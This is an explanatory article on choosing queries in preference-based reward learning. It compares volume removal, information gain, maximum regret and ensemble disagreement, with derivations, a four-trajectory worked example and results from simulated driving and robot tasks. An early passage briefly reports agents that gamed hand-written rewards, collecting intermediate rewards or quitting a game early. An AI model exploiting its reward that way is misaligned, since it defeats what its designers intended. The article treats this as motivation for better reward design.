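# Choosing which comparison to ask next: information gain, regret and upper-confidence bounds in preference-based reward learning

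## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a way to learn what a person wants from a machine by showing them two behaviours at a time and asking which is better. A program uses the answers to estimate a reward function, which scores behaviours by how much the person wants them, and the machine then looks for behaviour that scores well. Much of the method was developed in robotics. A closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now helps train language models.

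People answer slowly and each answer gives little information, so the choice of the next question matters. An acquisition function scores every possible question, and the system asks the one with the highest score. Information gain scores a question by how much its answer should reveal about the reward. Maximum regret favours comparisons between two behaviours where choosing the wrong one would lose a lot of reward, and upper-confidence bounds favour behaviours that might be very good. All of these rules can be used in the same learning loop.

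### Why comparisons, and why so few of them

The alternative to learning a reward from comparisons is to write the reward function by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where this went wrong, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. These agents maximised the reward their designers wrote down. For a household robot or a car in city traffic, it is hard even to say what the reward function should include.

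A person could also demonstrate the task, but good demonstrations are hard to give. A post from the Stanford AI Lab notes that even an expert drone pilot will not fly a given path as fast as possible, and that robot arms with many joints are harder still to steer. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Numerical ratings are difficult too, since few people could say precisely how good a robot's grasp was on a scale of 0 to 10. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) cited these problems with demonstrations and ratings as their reason for asking for comparisons, and had the system choose which comparisons to ask for.

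Comparisons are easy to give, but they carry little. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for these methods, note that one answer about a pair holds at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration records what the person did at every time step. The bill in human time can be large even for a toy problem. For his thesis Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, had ten people each answer 150 questions about a simulated car, and found that about 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving. The reward function in that task had four unknown numbers. (He generated the questions in batches, which saves computing time but usually takes more questions in all.)

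### The loop, step by step

1. Build a candidate pool of trajectories. A trajectory is one complete behaviour, such as the path of a car over a few seconds.
2. Score the possible queries with the acquisition function and put the best one to the person. A query is usually a pair of trajectories with the question "which of these two do you prefer?"
3. Record the answer.
4. Update the posterior, the probability distribution over possible reward functions given the answers so far.
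5. Go back to step 2, until the questions run out or the estimate is good enough.

Researchers fill the pool in different ways. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random actions. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) sampled 200 possible reward functions, computed the best path under each, and paired those paths with one another, which gave 40,000 pairs. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) also used only paths that are best under some reward, but first threw out implausible rewards, such as those that favour a crash. This gave 7,000 queries from 19 reward functions and 40 road situations. If no pair in the pool separates two rival reward functions, no scoring rule can find a query that does.

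**The reward.** Most of the robotics work describes each trajectory ξ by a short list of features φ(ξ), for example average speed and distance to the nearest car, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum:

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

The designer supplies the features. Only the weights w are unknown, so learning the reward means learning a handful of numbers.

Linearity is a strong assumption. Bıyık describes a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. The best shot under any linear reward lands near a corner of the robot's reachable area, so no choice of weights can express a preference for a target in the middle. A Gaussian process, which is a more flexible reward model, predicted people's answers significantly better after 15 questions. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept the hand-made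 driving features and added one that a neural network learns from the same comparisons, which also improved predictions.

**The answer.** People make mistakes, above all when two options are nearly equal. The usual model, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, makes the probability of an answer depend on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

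When two options have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to choose either. A reward difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. Doubling all the weights w keeps the ranking of behaviours the same but makes the person's choices more consistent. The size of w therefore also measures how noisy the person is, unless the designer adds a separate noise parameter.

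Wilde and colleagues built a learner that assumes the person picks the better option 85% of the time, however similar the two options are, and tested it on simulated people who answered by the logistic formula. The learner still did well, which suggests that the answer model need not be exact. Bıyık observes that all the answer models in his thesis treat the true preference as the most likely answer, but he cites earlier work in which people made consistently suboptimal choices under risk, even between two options. This is a more serious problem, because asking more questions averages out random mistakes but not a consistent bias.

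**The posterior.** Bayes' rule turns an answer into a new belief about the weights:

P(w | answer, query) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × P(w)

The update multiplies each candidate w's old probability by the probability it gave to the person's answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible weight vectors, each starting at 50%. Under the first, trajectory P beats Q by 2 points, so the chance of the answer "P" is 0.88. Under the second, P loses by 1 point and the chance is 0.27. If the person says "P", the first candidate's probability rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If the person gives the same answer to a second such question, it rises to about 91%. This calculation treats the two answers as independent once w is fixed, which is doubtful if the person answers the second question from memory.

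With continuous weights, there are infinitely many candidates and the posterior has no simple formula, so the standard method is to represent it by a set of samples of w. Bıyık and colleagues draw theirs with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Any average over the posterior can then be estimated by averaging over the samples. For example, to predict the next answer, the program computes the logistic probability under each sampled w and takes the mean.

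This becomes impractical when the reward function is a neural network with too many parameters to sample properly. Such a network is usually trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the answers already given as probable as possible under the logistic model. This yields a single reward function and no measure of uncertainty. Kaufmann and colleagues name an ensemble as the main alternative to a Bayesian posterior. Several networks are trained on the same answers, commonly from different random starting points, and the program treats the reward as uncertain where their scores disagree. An ensemble is cruder than a posterior because its members aren't guaranteed to differ as widely as the answers allow.

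The robotics methods choose questions greedily, picking the one that looks best now. They do this because planning the whole sequence in advance, allowing for every possible answer, would be ideal but is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently as the problem grows.

### What counts as having learned

A rule can look good or bad depending on the goal of the learning, and there are at least four possible goals.

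One is to recover the weights themselves. The usual measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weight vectors:

alignment = (w_learned · w_true) / (‖w_learned‖ ‖w_true‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Bıyık and colleagues average the cosine over 100 samples from the posterior, so a learner that is right on average but still unsure scores below 1. The cosine does not depend on the length of w.

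Someone who only wants the robot to behave well may not care about the weights. The measure for that goal is regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. It is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour that is best under the learned function. Relative reward is the true reward of the learned best behaviour divided by that of the truly best behaviour. For tasks with rewards, Wilde and colleagues define regret as one minus this ratio. The ratio is easy to read but needs a meaningful zero. If the best behaviour is worth 5 and the learned one 3, relative reward is 0.6. Adding 10 to every reward raises it to 0.87 without changing any preference.

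The two measures can differ widely. When Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task, the errors in the weights spread out evenly, while the errors in the resulting paths bunched around a few values, because many different weights lead to practically the same drive. One argument for alignment is that perfectly learned weights carry over to any new situation, while a path that is good in one situation may not be good in another. Wilde and colleagues tested this by moving the other car and checking which training error better predicted the error in the new scene. The path error had a correlation of 0.92 with the new error, and the weight error only 0.28. With a larger set of driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In a third task, where a mobile robot crossed a building with favoured and forbidden areas, neither training error was predictive, since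 learning about one corridor gives little information about another. So regret seems the better guide to later behaviour when the features describe the whole drive, but the results don't support a much broader claim.

A third aim is to rank all behaviours correctly, including mediocre ones. This matters when a later training process will use the reward to score behaviour of every quality, as in RLHF. Researchers test the ranking by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the learned reward predicts correctly. Even in RLHF, accurate predictions do not guarantee a good policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that fitting a reward to comparisons and then using it to train an agent are different objectives, and that the mismatch can leave the agent with a suboptimal policy.

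Finally, the goal may be to perform well while still learning. Cumulative regret adds up the reward lost over all the options shown, so a terrible option increases regret even if the answer was informative. Bıyık states that his query methods assume an offline training phase, in which showing bad trajectories does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for videos of a simulated car, but less so for a person walking in an exoskeleton. In a validation test with exoskeleton users, the experimenters avoided gaits that the model placed in a "region of avoidance", to spare people discomfort.

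### The Driver simulator

Many of the robotics comparisons use the same small test bed, usually called Driver. It shows, from above, a car sharing a three-lane road with another vehicle, and a trajectory is one short drive. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes a drive with four features: distance to the nearest lane centre, speed, heading, and distance to the other car. Other versions have more. Basu and colleagues used seven, including one for keeping to the right-hand lane and one against driving backwards.

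Most of these experiments simulate the person answering the queries. The experimenter draws a weight vector of length one at random and hides it from the learner. For each query, a program computes the reward of both drives under the hidden weights, uses the logistic model to calculate the probability of choosing each drive, and draws an answer at random with those probabilities. After every answer, the experimenter can compare the learned weights with the hidden ones, which is impossible with a real person, whose weights are unknown. Bıyık and colleagues did this with 100 hidden weight vectors, and Wilde and colleagues ran 200 trials of ten questions each.

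This makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but it involves some odd choices. How often the simulated person errs depends on the scale of the features. Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of one under random driving, so the rewards of two random drives typically differ by a point or two, and wrong answers are fairly common. The hidden weights can also be strange. Wilde and colleagues remark that some of their simulated users reward the car for *not* following the road.

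Real drivers' reward functions are much more alike than randomly drawn ones. In Bıyık's study, eight of the ten participants had very similar reward functions. Of the other two, one would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. A score averaged over random weights therefore depends heavily on preferences that few real drivers have, and the rule that scores best may not be the best for ordinary people.

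### A four-trajectory example

A much smaller problem shows the differences between the rules more clearly. It has four trajectories, A, B, C and D, whose rewards depend on two independent fair coin flips. The first flip determines whether A is worth 5 and B 3, or the reverse. The second determines whether C is worth 2 and D −2, or the reverse. There are therefore four possible reward functions, each with probability one quarter.

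| First coin | Second coin | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 5 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| heads | tails | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| tails | heads | 3 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| tails | tails | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2 |

The person knows how both coins fell and answers according to the logistic model. A and B always differ by 2 points, so the person picks the better one 88% of the time. C and D differ by 4 points, which raises this to 98%. The answer to a question that mixes the pairs depends on both coins. For example, A is worth 1, 3, 5 or 7 points more than C, depending on how the coins fell.

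Before the first question, A and B each have an expected reward of 4, and C and D each have an expected reward of 0. The best trajectory has a reward of 5 however the coins landed. Recommending A or B gives a regret of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the expected regret is 1. Recommending C or D gives an expected regret of 5.

The example fits the linear form with weights w = (1, s, t), where s and t are +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and features (4, 1, 0) for A, (4, −1, 0) for B, (0, 0, 2) for C and (0, 0, −2) for D. If a learner gets exactly one coin wrong, alignment is one third, whichever coin it is. If it is the first coin, the learner recommends the wrong one of A and B, so regret is 2 and relative reward is 0.6. If it is the second, the learner would rank C and D the wrong way round, but its recommendation is still right, so regret is 0 and relative reward is 1.

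Even that figure depends on how the features are scaled. Halving the third feature and doubling its weight leaves every reward unchanged, but alignment becomes two thirds for a mistake about the first coin and minus one third for a mistake about the second.

Cumulative regret is a different measure of the questions again. Showing A and B adds 2 points of regret, since one of them is the best and the other falls 2 short. Showing C and D adds 10, because they fall 3 and 7 short.

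## Information gain: asking what reveals most about the reward

Before information gain, robots usually chose comparisons by volume removal, the rule in Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 paper. Both rules use samples from the posterior and the same model of how people answer. Volume removal scores a comparison only by how unpredictable the answer is, while information gain also accounts for how reliably the person could answer.

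### Volume removal

Suppose the person never makes a mistake. If they prefer A to B and the reward is linear, then w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) must be positive, and the program can discard every weight vector for which it isn't. The question cuts the space of weights with a flat surface through the origin, and the answer removes one side. Nobody knows in advance which side the answer will remove, so the safest question cuts the remaining space in half.

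Real people do make mistakes, so an answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. The rule therefore uses a softer idea of volume, which Bıyık sets out in his thesis. Before the program rescales the updated probabilities of the weights, they add up to less than one. Their sum is the predicted probability of the answer, and the rule counts the shortfall as the volume removed. Since the answer is still unknown, the program takes the expectation over the possible answers:

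expected volume removed = Σ P(answer) × (1 − P(answer)) = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

If the program predicts the first of two options with probability p, this equals 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is 50%.

A prediction of 50% can mean two different things. Half of the plausible reward functions may strongly favour A and the other half B. Or A and B may be equally good under every plausible reward function, so the person will choose at random. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, although only the first will reveal much about the reward.

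The extreme case is the trivial query, which compares a trajectory with itself. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that this query always maximizes the expected volume removed. Each answer has a predicted probability of one half, so the expected volume removed is one half, which no other pair can exceed. But either answer halves the probability of every weight vector, so the posterior is unchanged after rescaling.

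Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this was because the search for the best pair has many local peaks, and the search program tended to stop at one of them. The pairs at these local peaks were often more informative than the pair at the global peak, so by their account a better optimiser would have produced worse questions.

Even if the program rules out identical trajectories, a milder version of the problem remains. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car learning how fast to merge into traffic. If every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally plausible, a program that tries to halve the range may ask a passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, which the passenger could not do, although a perfect judge could.

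### Deriving information gain

Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. An answer that goes one way 88% of the time has an entropy of 0.53 bits.

The information gain of a query is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about w:

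gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

This is awkward to compute directly. The program would have to estimate the entropy of a continuous distribution from samples, and do so again for every possible answer to every query in the pool. Fortunately, Bayes' rule offers a way round. The gain is also the average of log₂[P(w | answer) / P(w)] over the weights and answers, and by Bayes' rule that ratio equals P(answer | w) / P(answer). Substituting gives

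gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Now the program only needs to compute the entropy of an answer with two possible values, which is easy. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the reward function exactly, because the person's answers are inconsistent. A good question therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give reliably.

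For a choice between two options, the first term rises and falls with 2p(1 − p), so by itself it would rank queries as volume removal does. The second term changes this ranking. For the trivial query, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score. If half the plausible reward functions strongly favour each option, the first term is 1 bit and the second is close to zero, so the gain is close to its maximum of 1 bit.

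This is why Bıyık and colleagues say the rule selects easy questions, although it has no separate bonus for easiness. "Easy" here means only that the two options differ a lot in reward under the assumed answer model. A comparison of two long, confusing videos can therefore score well if their rewards differ enough. Bıyık and colleagues list their dependence on the accuracy of the human model as a limitation.

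In practice the program draws M samples of w from the posterior and estimates the gain as

gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_answer Σ_w P(answer | w) × log₂[ M × P(answer | w) / Σ_w′ P(answer | w′) ]

The ratio inside the logarithm compares the probability of an answer under one sample with its average over all the samples. If all the samples give the same probabilities, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the query scores zero. The computation is of the same order as for volume removal. With 100 samples and a pool of 500,000 pairs, the program must calculate 50 million logistic probabilities per question, each of which is simple to compute.

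The theoretical support for choosing questions greedily is weaker than it first appeared. In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues argued that a greedy sequence of questions is provably close to the best possible one because information has diminishing returns, meaning that a question is worth no more at the end of a list than at the start. The 2020 paper drops this claim. Diminishing returns hold for a list fixed in advance, but a particular answer can make the next question more valuable, for example by casting doubt on what seemed settled. The guarantee requires a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks. Volume removal has a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, which is a poor measure of learning. The case for information gain therefore rests mainly on experiments.

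### Scoring the four trajectories

These are the scores of the possible first questions in the four-trajectory example, along with the trivial query A–A:

| Query | Chance of first option | Entropy of predicted answer (bits) | Expected entropy once reward is known (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| A–B | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
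| C–D | 50% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| A–C | 92% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The other mixed pairs (A–D, B–C and B–D) have the same scores as A–C. All four are poor questions because the person will almost certainly pick A or B over C or D, so the program can predict the answer. Volume removal also gives these pairs a low score, but it can't choose between the other three rows.

Maximizing information gain means choosing C–D. The program's uncertainty is the same for A–B, but the person is more likely to answer C–D correctly because C and D differ more in reward. The answer will almost certainly reveal how the second coin fell.

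The answer to C–D doesn't help identify the best trajectory, which is A or B however the second coin fell. The program still can't determine which of the two to recommend, and its expected regret is still 1. It then asks A–B, which would still yield 0.47 bits, while a second C–D question would yield only 0.09. In this example, the program wastes one question. With many features, the reward could contain many such details that are easy to learn but irrelevant to the best behaviour. This is the main objection to scoring questions by what they reveal about the weights.

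### Tests against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks. The first was Driver, and the second was an abstract linear system whose six state variables were also the features of the reward. In the third, Tosser, a robot throws a capsule-shaped object towards baskets. In the fourth, a Fetch robot arm reaches for a target among obstacles. In each task, 100 simulated people with random weights answered the questions.

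Alignment rose faster with information gain in all four tasks. Information gain still did better when the researchers removed the pool of 500,000 random pairs and let the program optimise over all possible trajectories, so the pool was not the reason. They ran this test on every task except Fetch.

They also counted wrong answers, where the person chose the option with the lower reward. Volume removal produced more of these, especially among the early questions. That helps explain its slower learning, since an early wrong answer shifts the posterior in the wrong direction and later questions are based on that posterior. But information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than picking questions at random. It seems that volume removal selected unusually hard questions, while those selected by information gain were of roughly ordinary difficulty.

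The set-up also suits information gain. The simulated people follow exactly the answer model that the program assumes, so the second term in the formula is correct by construction. Alignment measures how well the program has learned the weights, which is what information gain is designed to improve. The experiments give strong evidence that information gain learns the weights better than volume removal does, but they don't test whether learning the weights is the right goal.

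**An "about equal" option.** One could try to repair volume removal by letting people decline to choose. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, the probabilities become

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

where δ is the smallest difference that the person can notice. Setting δ to zero gives back the ordinary choice. With δ = 1, the value in the experiments, a person shown two identical trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time.

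The trivial query is then no longer the best one under volume removal, because the three answers are not equally likely. In the four-trajectory example, the expected volume removed becomes 0.65 for A–B, 0.64 for the trivial query and 0.54 for C–D. The repair is only partial, because volume removal still ranks a comparison of two identical trajectories above C–D, the most informative query available. Information gain is still zero for the trivial query and rises slightly for A–B and C–D, to 0.52 and 0.90 bits.

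The simulation results are consistent with this explanation. The option greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still performed better in every task. People also gave fewer wrong answers under both rules when they had the option.

The option may help because it prevents some wrong answers, and also because an answer of "about equal" is itself informative. To separate these effects, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded every "about equal" answer. Learning slowed in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, so the answers did carry information there, but discarding them made very little difference in the linear system. The program doesn't need to be given δ beforehand. In another test, each simulated person had a different δ between 0 and 2, which the program learned along with the weights, and the option still beat a forced choice.

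Fifteen people answered questions about Driver and Tosser, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They could not answer "about equal". After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

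Participants found the questions from information gain easier in all three tasks. In Driver and Tosser they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. For those two tasks, the researchers computed the best trajectory under each learned reward function and showed people both. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory from information gain.

This last result matters more than the ratings because it concerns behaviour and the judges were the people whose preferences the program had learned. But the comparison was only with volume removal, in two simulated tasks with 15 people. The researchers also asked everyone to rank the features at the start, to encourage consistent answers. Without first thinking about what they wanted, people might answer less consistently, and the program's answer model would then fit them less well.

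The right question depends on what the program has already learned about the reward weights, so a better starting point can help. Bıyık and colleagues first gave the program a demonstration, which they treated as evidence about the weights. In a simulation with volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions brought the program as far as 30 questions without a demonstration in Driver, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in Fetch. In Fetch, three demonstrations worked less well than one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

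When questions are chosen by information gain, giving the program demonstrations before the questions is provably at least as informative as giving them afterwards. The demonstration is equally informative either way, but the program can choose more targeted questions if it already has the demonstration. In simulations, the order made a small but consistent difference, while leaving out the demonstration made a large one, particularly in the first few questions.

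### When the reward is not a weighted sum

More flexible reward models need other ways to represent what the program doesn't know, but the formula for information gain stays the same.

**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process does without weights and describes the uncertainty about the rewards themselves. It gives any two trajectories a joint normal distribution over their rewards, and similar trajectories have strongly correlated rewards. Bıyık extends the information-gain rule to this model. For a comparison, only the difference in reward matters, and its variance is

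Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

The best queries compare trajectories whose difference in reward has an expected value near zero and a large variance, because then either trajectory may turn out to be much better. Two trajectories with very uncertain rewards can still make a poor query if they are almost the same, because the covariance of their rewards cancels most of the variance and the difference is already known to be small.

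For neural networks, the popular shortcut is to ask about the pair on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) defines disagreement as the variance of the predicted choice across the networks. In effect, the program looks for the pair that splits the networks' predictions most evenly between A and B.

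Counting votes takes little compute, but it ignores how far apart each network scores the two options. Suppose half the networks put A ahead by 0.1 points and half put B ahead by 0.1. The vote is evenly split, but the person's answer will be close to a coin toss and carries only about 0.002 bits. A pair with differences of 4 points in each direction has the same split and carries 0.87 bits. So vote disagreement, much like volume removal, can favor questions whose answers reveal little. The variance of the predicted probabilities would do better, since a network that scores A and B almost equally predicts a probability near 50%.

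Disagreement within a small ensemble is also a coarse way to rank pairs. Five networks can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so disagreement can take only three values. In a pool of 150,000 pairs, the size Zhou and Biyik used, a great many pairs will tie for the highest disagreement.

**Subspace inference.** Zhou and Biyik's own method keeps a proper posterior for a neural network but restricts it to a small part of the parameter space. This is worthwhile because a Gaussian posterior needs a covariance for every pair of parameters. For 5,000 parameters that would mean a matrix with 25 million entries, while for 200 it has 40,000. The method, which they call PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

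1. Train the network on eight answered comparisons by ordinary gradient descent, and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. Find the directions in which the snapshots vary most. From now on the network can move only along these directions, so that its parameters are θ = Az + θ*. Here θ* is the last snapshot, A holds the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Start with a Gaussian belief about z.
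4. Draw 100 samples of z, turn each one into a full network, and use them to compute the information gain of the queries in the pool.
5. Ask the best query and update the belief about z with an extended Kalman filter, then go back to step 4.

Engineers commonly use Kalman filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the filter compares the person's answer with the predicted probability and shifts the mean of z in proportion to the error. The logistic curve would make the posterior non-Gaussian, so the filter approximates the curve with a straight line near the current estimate. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas the other methods in the experiments retrain on all the answers so far.

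Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated behaviour, including running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and movement through mazes. Simulated people answered 60 questions about short clips, getting roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik then scored the learned reward by how probable it made the answers to 3,000 held-out comparisons.

A run of the subspace method with actively chosen questions took about 12 minutes. An ensemble of five networks took about five times as long. A Laplace approximation, which fits one network and then places a Gaussian around its weights, took almost 6 hours, and sampling the posterior of the network's last layer took 13 hours. The subspace method also predicted the held-out answers significantly better than the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble.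 Its advantage over last-layer sampling was not significant (p = 0.064).

For the choice of questions, a different comparison matters more. Each method also ran with random questions, and Zhou and Biyik measured how much information gain improved on them over the whole learning curve:

| Method | Information gain minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
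| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions well helped the ensemble most and made little or no difference to the subspace method. Zhou and Biyik write in one place that the active versions of all five methods beat their random versions, but their tests support this for only three. With random questions, the subspace method matched or beat every rival, even when the rivals chose their questions actively. In these tasks, improving how a method learned from the answers helped more than improving how it picked the questions.

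Information gain was nevertheless the best of the three rules they tried, followed by disagreement and then the entropy of the predicted answer. The entropy rule is the first term of information gain without the second, so its poor result suggests that the person's reliability matters for neural networks too. Even the two strongest learners, the subspace method and last-layer sampling, did no better with either of these simpler rules than with random questions.

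The subspace method's filter needs careful noise settings, because with some the network overfits after a few questions and with others it hardly learns. Its single Gaussian also suits one person better than a group. When Zhou and Biyik trained on answers from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed, none of the five methods predicted the answers well.

Finally, they used the learned rewards to train policies, the programs that control the robot. The five methods had differed clearly in how well they predicted people's answers, but their rewards produced about equally good policies. These policies matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

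## Maximum regret and other rules that look at behaviour

A passenger who cares ten times as much about safety as about speed will probably want the same drive as one who cares twelve times as much. A question that distinguishes them reduces uncertainty about the weights, so it has positive information gain, but the answer doesn't change what the car will do. Wilde and colleagues raised this objection to both volume removal and information gain. Their rule, maximum regret, scores a comparison by how much a person would lose if the robot chose one behaviour when that person wanted the other.

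In earlier work they had tried a more direct remedy, which was to group together all the weight vectors that have the same best path and ask the question that should rule out the most groups. But in some tasks every available question rules out only a few groups, so learning is slow. Counting groups also treats separating two nearly identical drives as equal to separating a safe drive from a crash, whereas regret takes the size of the difference into account.

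*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had already used regret to choose questions. In tests on randomly generated decision problems, one version of the method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown reward parameter. A program can therefore find good behaviour without learning every reward precisely, although this one needed more questions to prove that its policy was near-optimal.

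### How maximum regret chooses a question

Suppose the program settles on the weights w, and the robot follows the best path under w. If the true weights are w′, the person would have preferred a different path, and the loss is the regret R(w, w′). The opposite mistake costs R(w′, w). Maximum regret adds the two losses and multiplies the sum by the posterior probability of each weight vector:

score(w, w′) = P(w | answers) × P(w′ | answers) × [R(w, w′) + R(w′, w)]

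The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a set of possible weight vectors at random. Wilde and colleagues used 200 in their driving tasks.
2. Compute the best path under each one.
3. For every pair of weight vectors, compute the regret in both directions.
4. Multiply the sum by the two posterior probabilities, and show the person the two paths that belong to the highest-scoring pair.
5. Update the probabilities with the answer and return to step 4.
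6. After the last question, take the average of the weight vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and return the best path under that average.

The probabilities keep the program from asking about high-regret but implausible mistakes. If we assume people pick the better path 85% of the time, each answer multiplies the probability of a weight vector by 0.85 when the two agree and by 0.15 when they don't. A weight vector that has contradicted two more answers than another is 3% as likely, so a pair that includes it needs about 32 times the regret to get the same score.

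Scoring takes little computation once the program has the best paths. Bıyık notes that information gain requires a sum over the possible answers to each question, while maximum regret can be calculated without considering them. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) makes the same point and uses maximum regret with sliders as well as choices.

Before the first answer, all weight vectors are equally likely, so the formula chooses a question by regret alone, and the program asks about the pair with the highest regret in its sample. The formula also scores pairs of weight vectors rather than pairs of paths. If one path is best under 100 of the 200 samples and another is best under only one, the first path gets no extra credit for being more likely to be the user's favourite.

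Where the robot minimises a cost, Wilde and colleagues define the regret R(w, w′) as the cost of the chosen path divided by the cost of the best path, both under w′. Identical paths have a ratio of 1, so they still get a positive score. The formula could therefore select a comparison of a path with itself, unless the program excludes such pairs or subtracts 1 from the ratio. Where the robot maximises a reward, they define regret as one minus relative reward, which is zero for identical paths.

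That version fails when rewards can be negative. If the best path is worth −1 and the chosen one −3, one minus the ratio is −2, so the worse path appears to have negative regret. If the best path is worth 0, the ratio is undefined. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. On the advice of Wilde and colleagues, they instead used the difference in reward between the best path and the chosen one.

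Bıyık also uses the difference between rewards, which, unlike the ratio, stays the same if every reward rises by the same amount. But the difference doubles if all the weights double, so weight vectors of different lengths are hard to compare.

### The four trajectories again

In that example, only A or B can be the best trajectory, so C and D never enter the candidate pool. A–B is the only pair with any regret, so the program asks about it.

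The person answers this question wrongly 12% of the time and a wrong recommendation loses 2 points, so the answer cuts the expected regret from 1.00 to 0.24. C–D, the question with the highest information gain, leaves it at 1.00. A–C lowers it slightly, to 0.89. The person will choose A 92% of the time, which reveals little, but if they choose C, A is probably worse than B.

After the first answer, A–B is still the only pair in the pool, so the program asks about it again. This second question can't lower the expected regret by itself. If the two answers agree, the recommendation stays the same. If they conflict, they cancel out and the program has to guess again. But with a third answer it can follow the majority, which lowers the expected regret to 0.08 if the answers are independent. A rule that scored each question by the immediate fall in expected regret would score the second question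 zero. Maximum regret avoids this problem because it scores a question by the size of the possible mistake, regardless of whether one more answer would prevent it.

### Tests against information gain

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in three simulated tasks, asking ten questions in each of 200 trials. They measured both the error in the weights and the path error, which is the learned path's regret as a proportion of the best path's value.

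In Driver, which has four features, information gain learned the weights better, but the two rules learned equally good paths. Maximum regret was ahead between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead after the last two.

The second task, Extended Driver, added features such as the distance travelled, sideways movement, acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car. Both rules learned the weights poorly. Information gain started with the lower path error, but maximum regret had the lower error by the fourth question. Information gain made little progress after the sixth question, and its median error after ten questions was about 0.05. By the eighth question, the mean and median errors for maximum regret were close to zero and three quarters of its trials had nearly converged.

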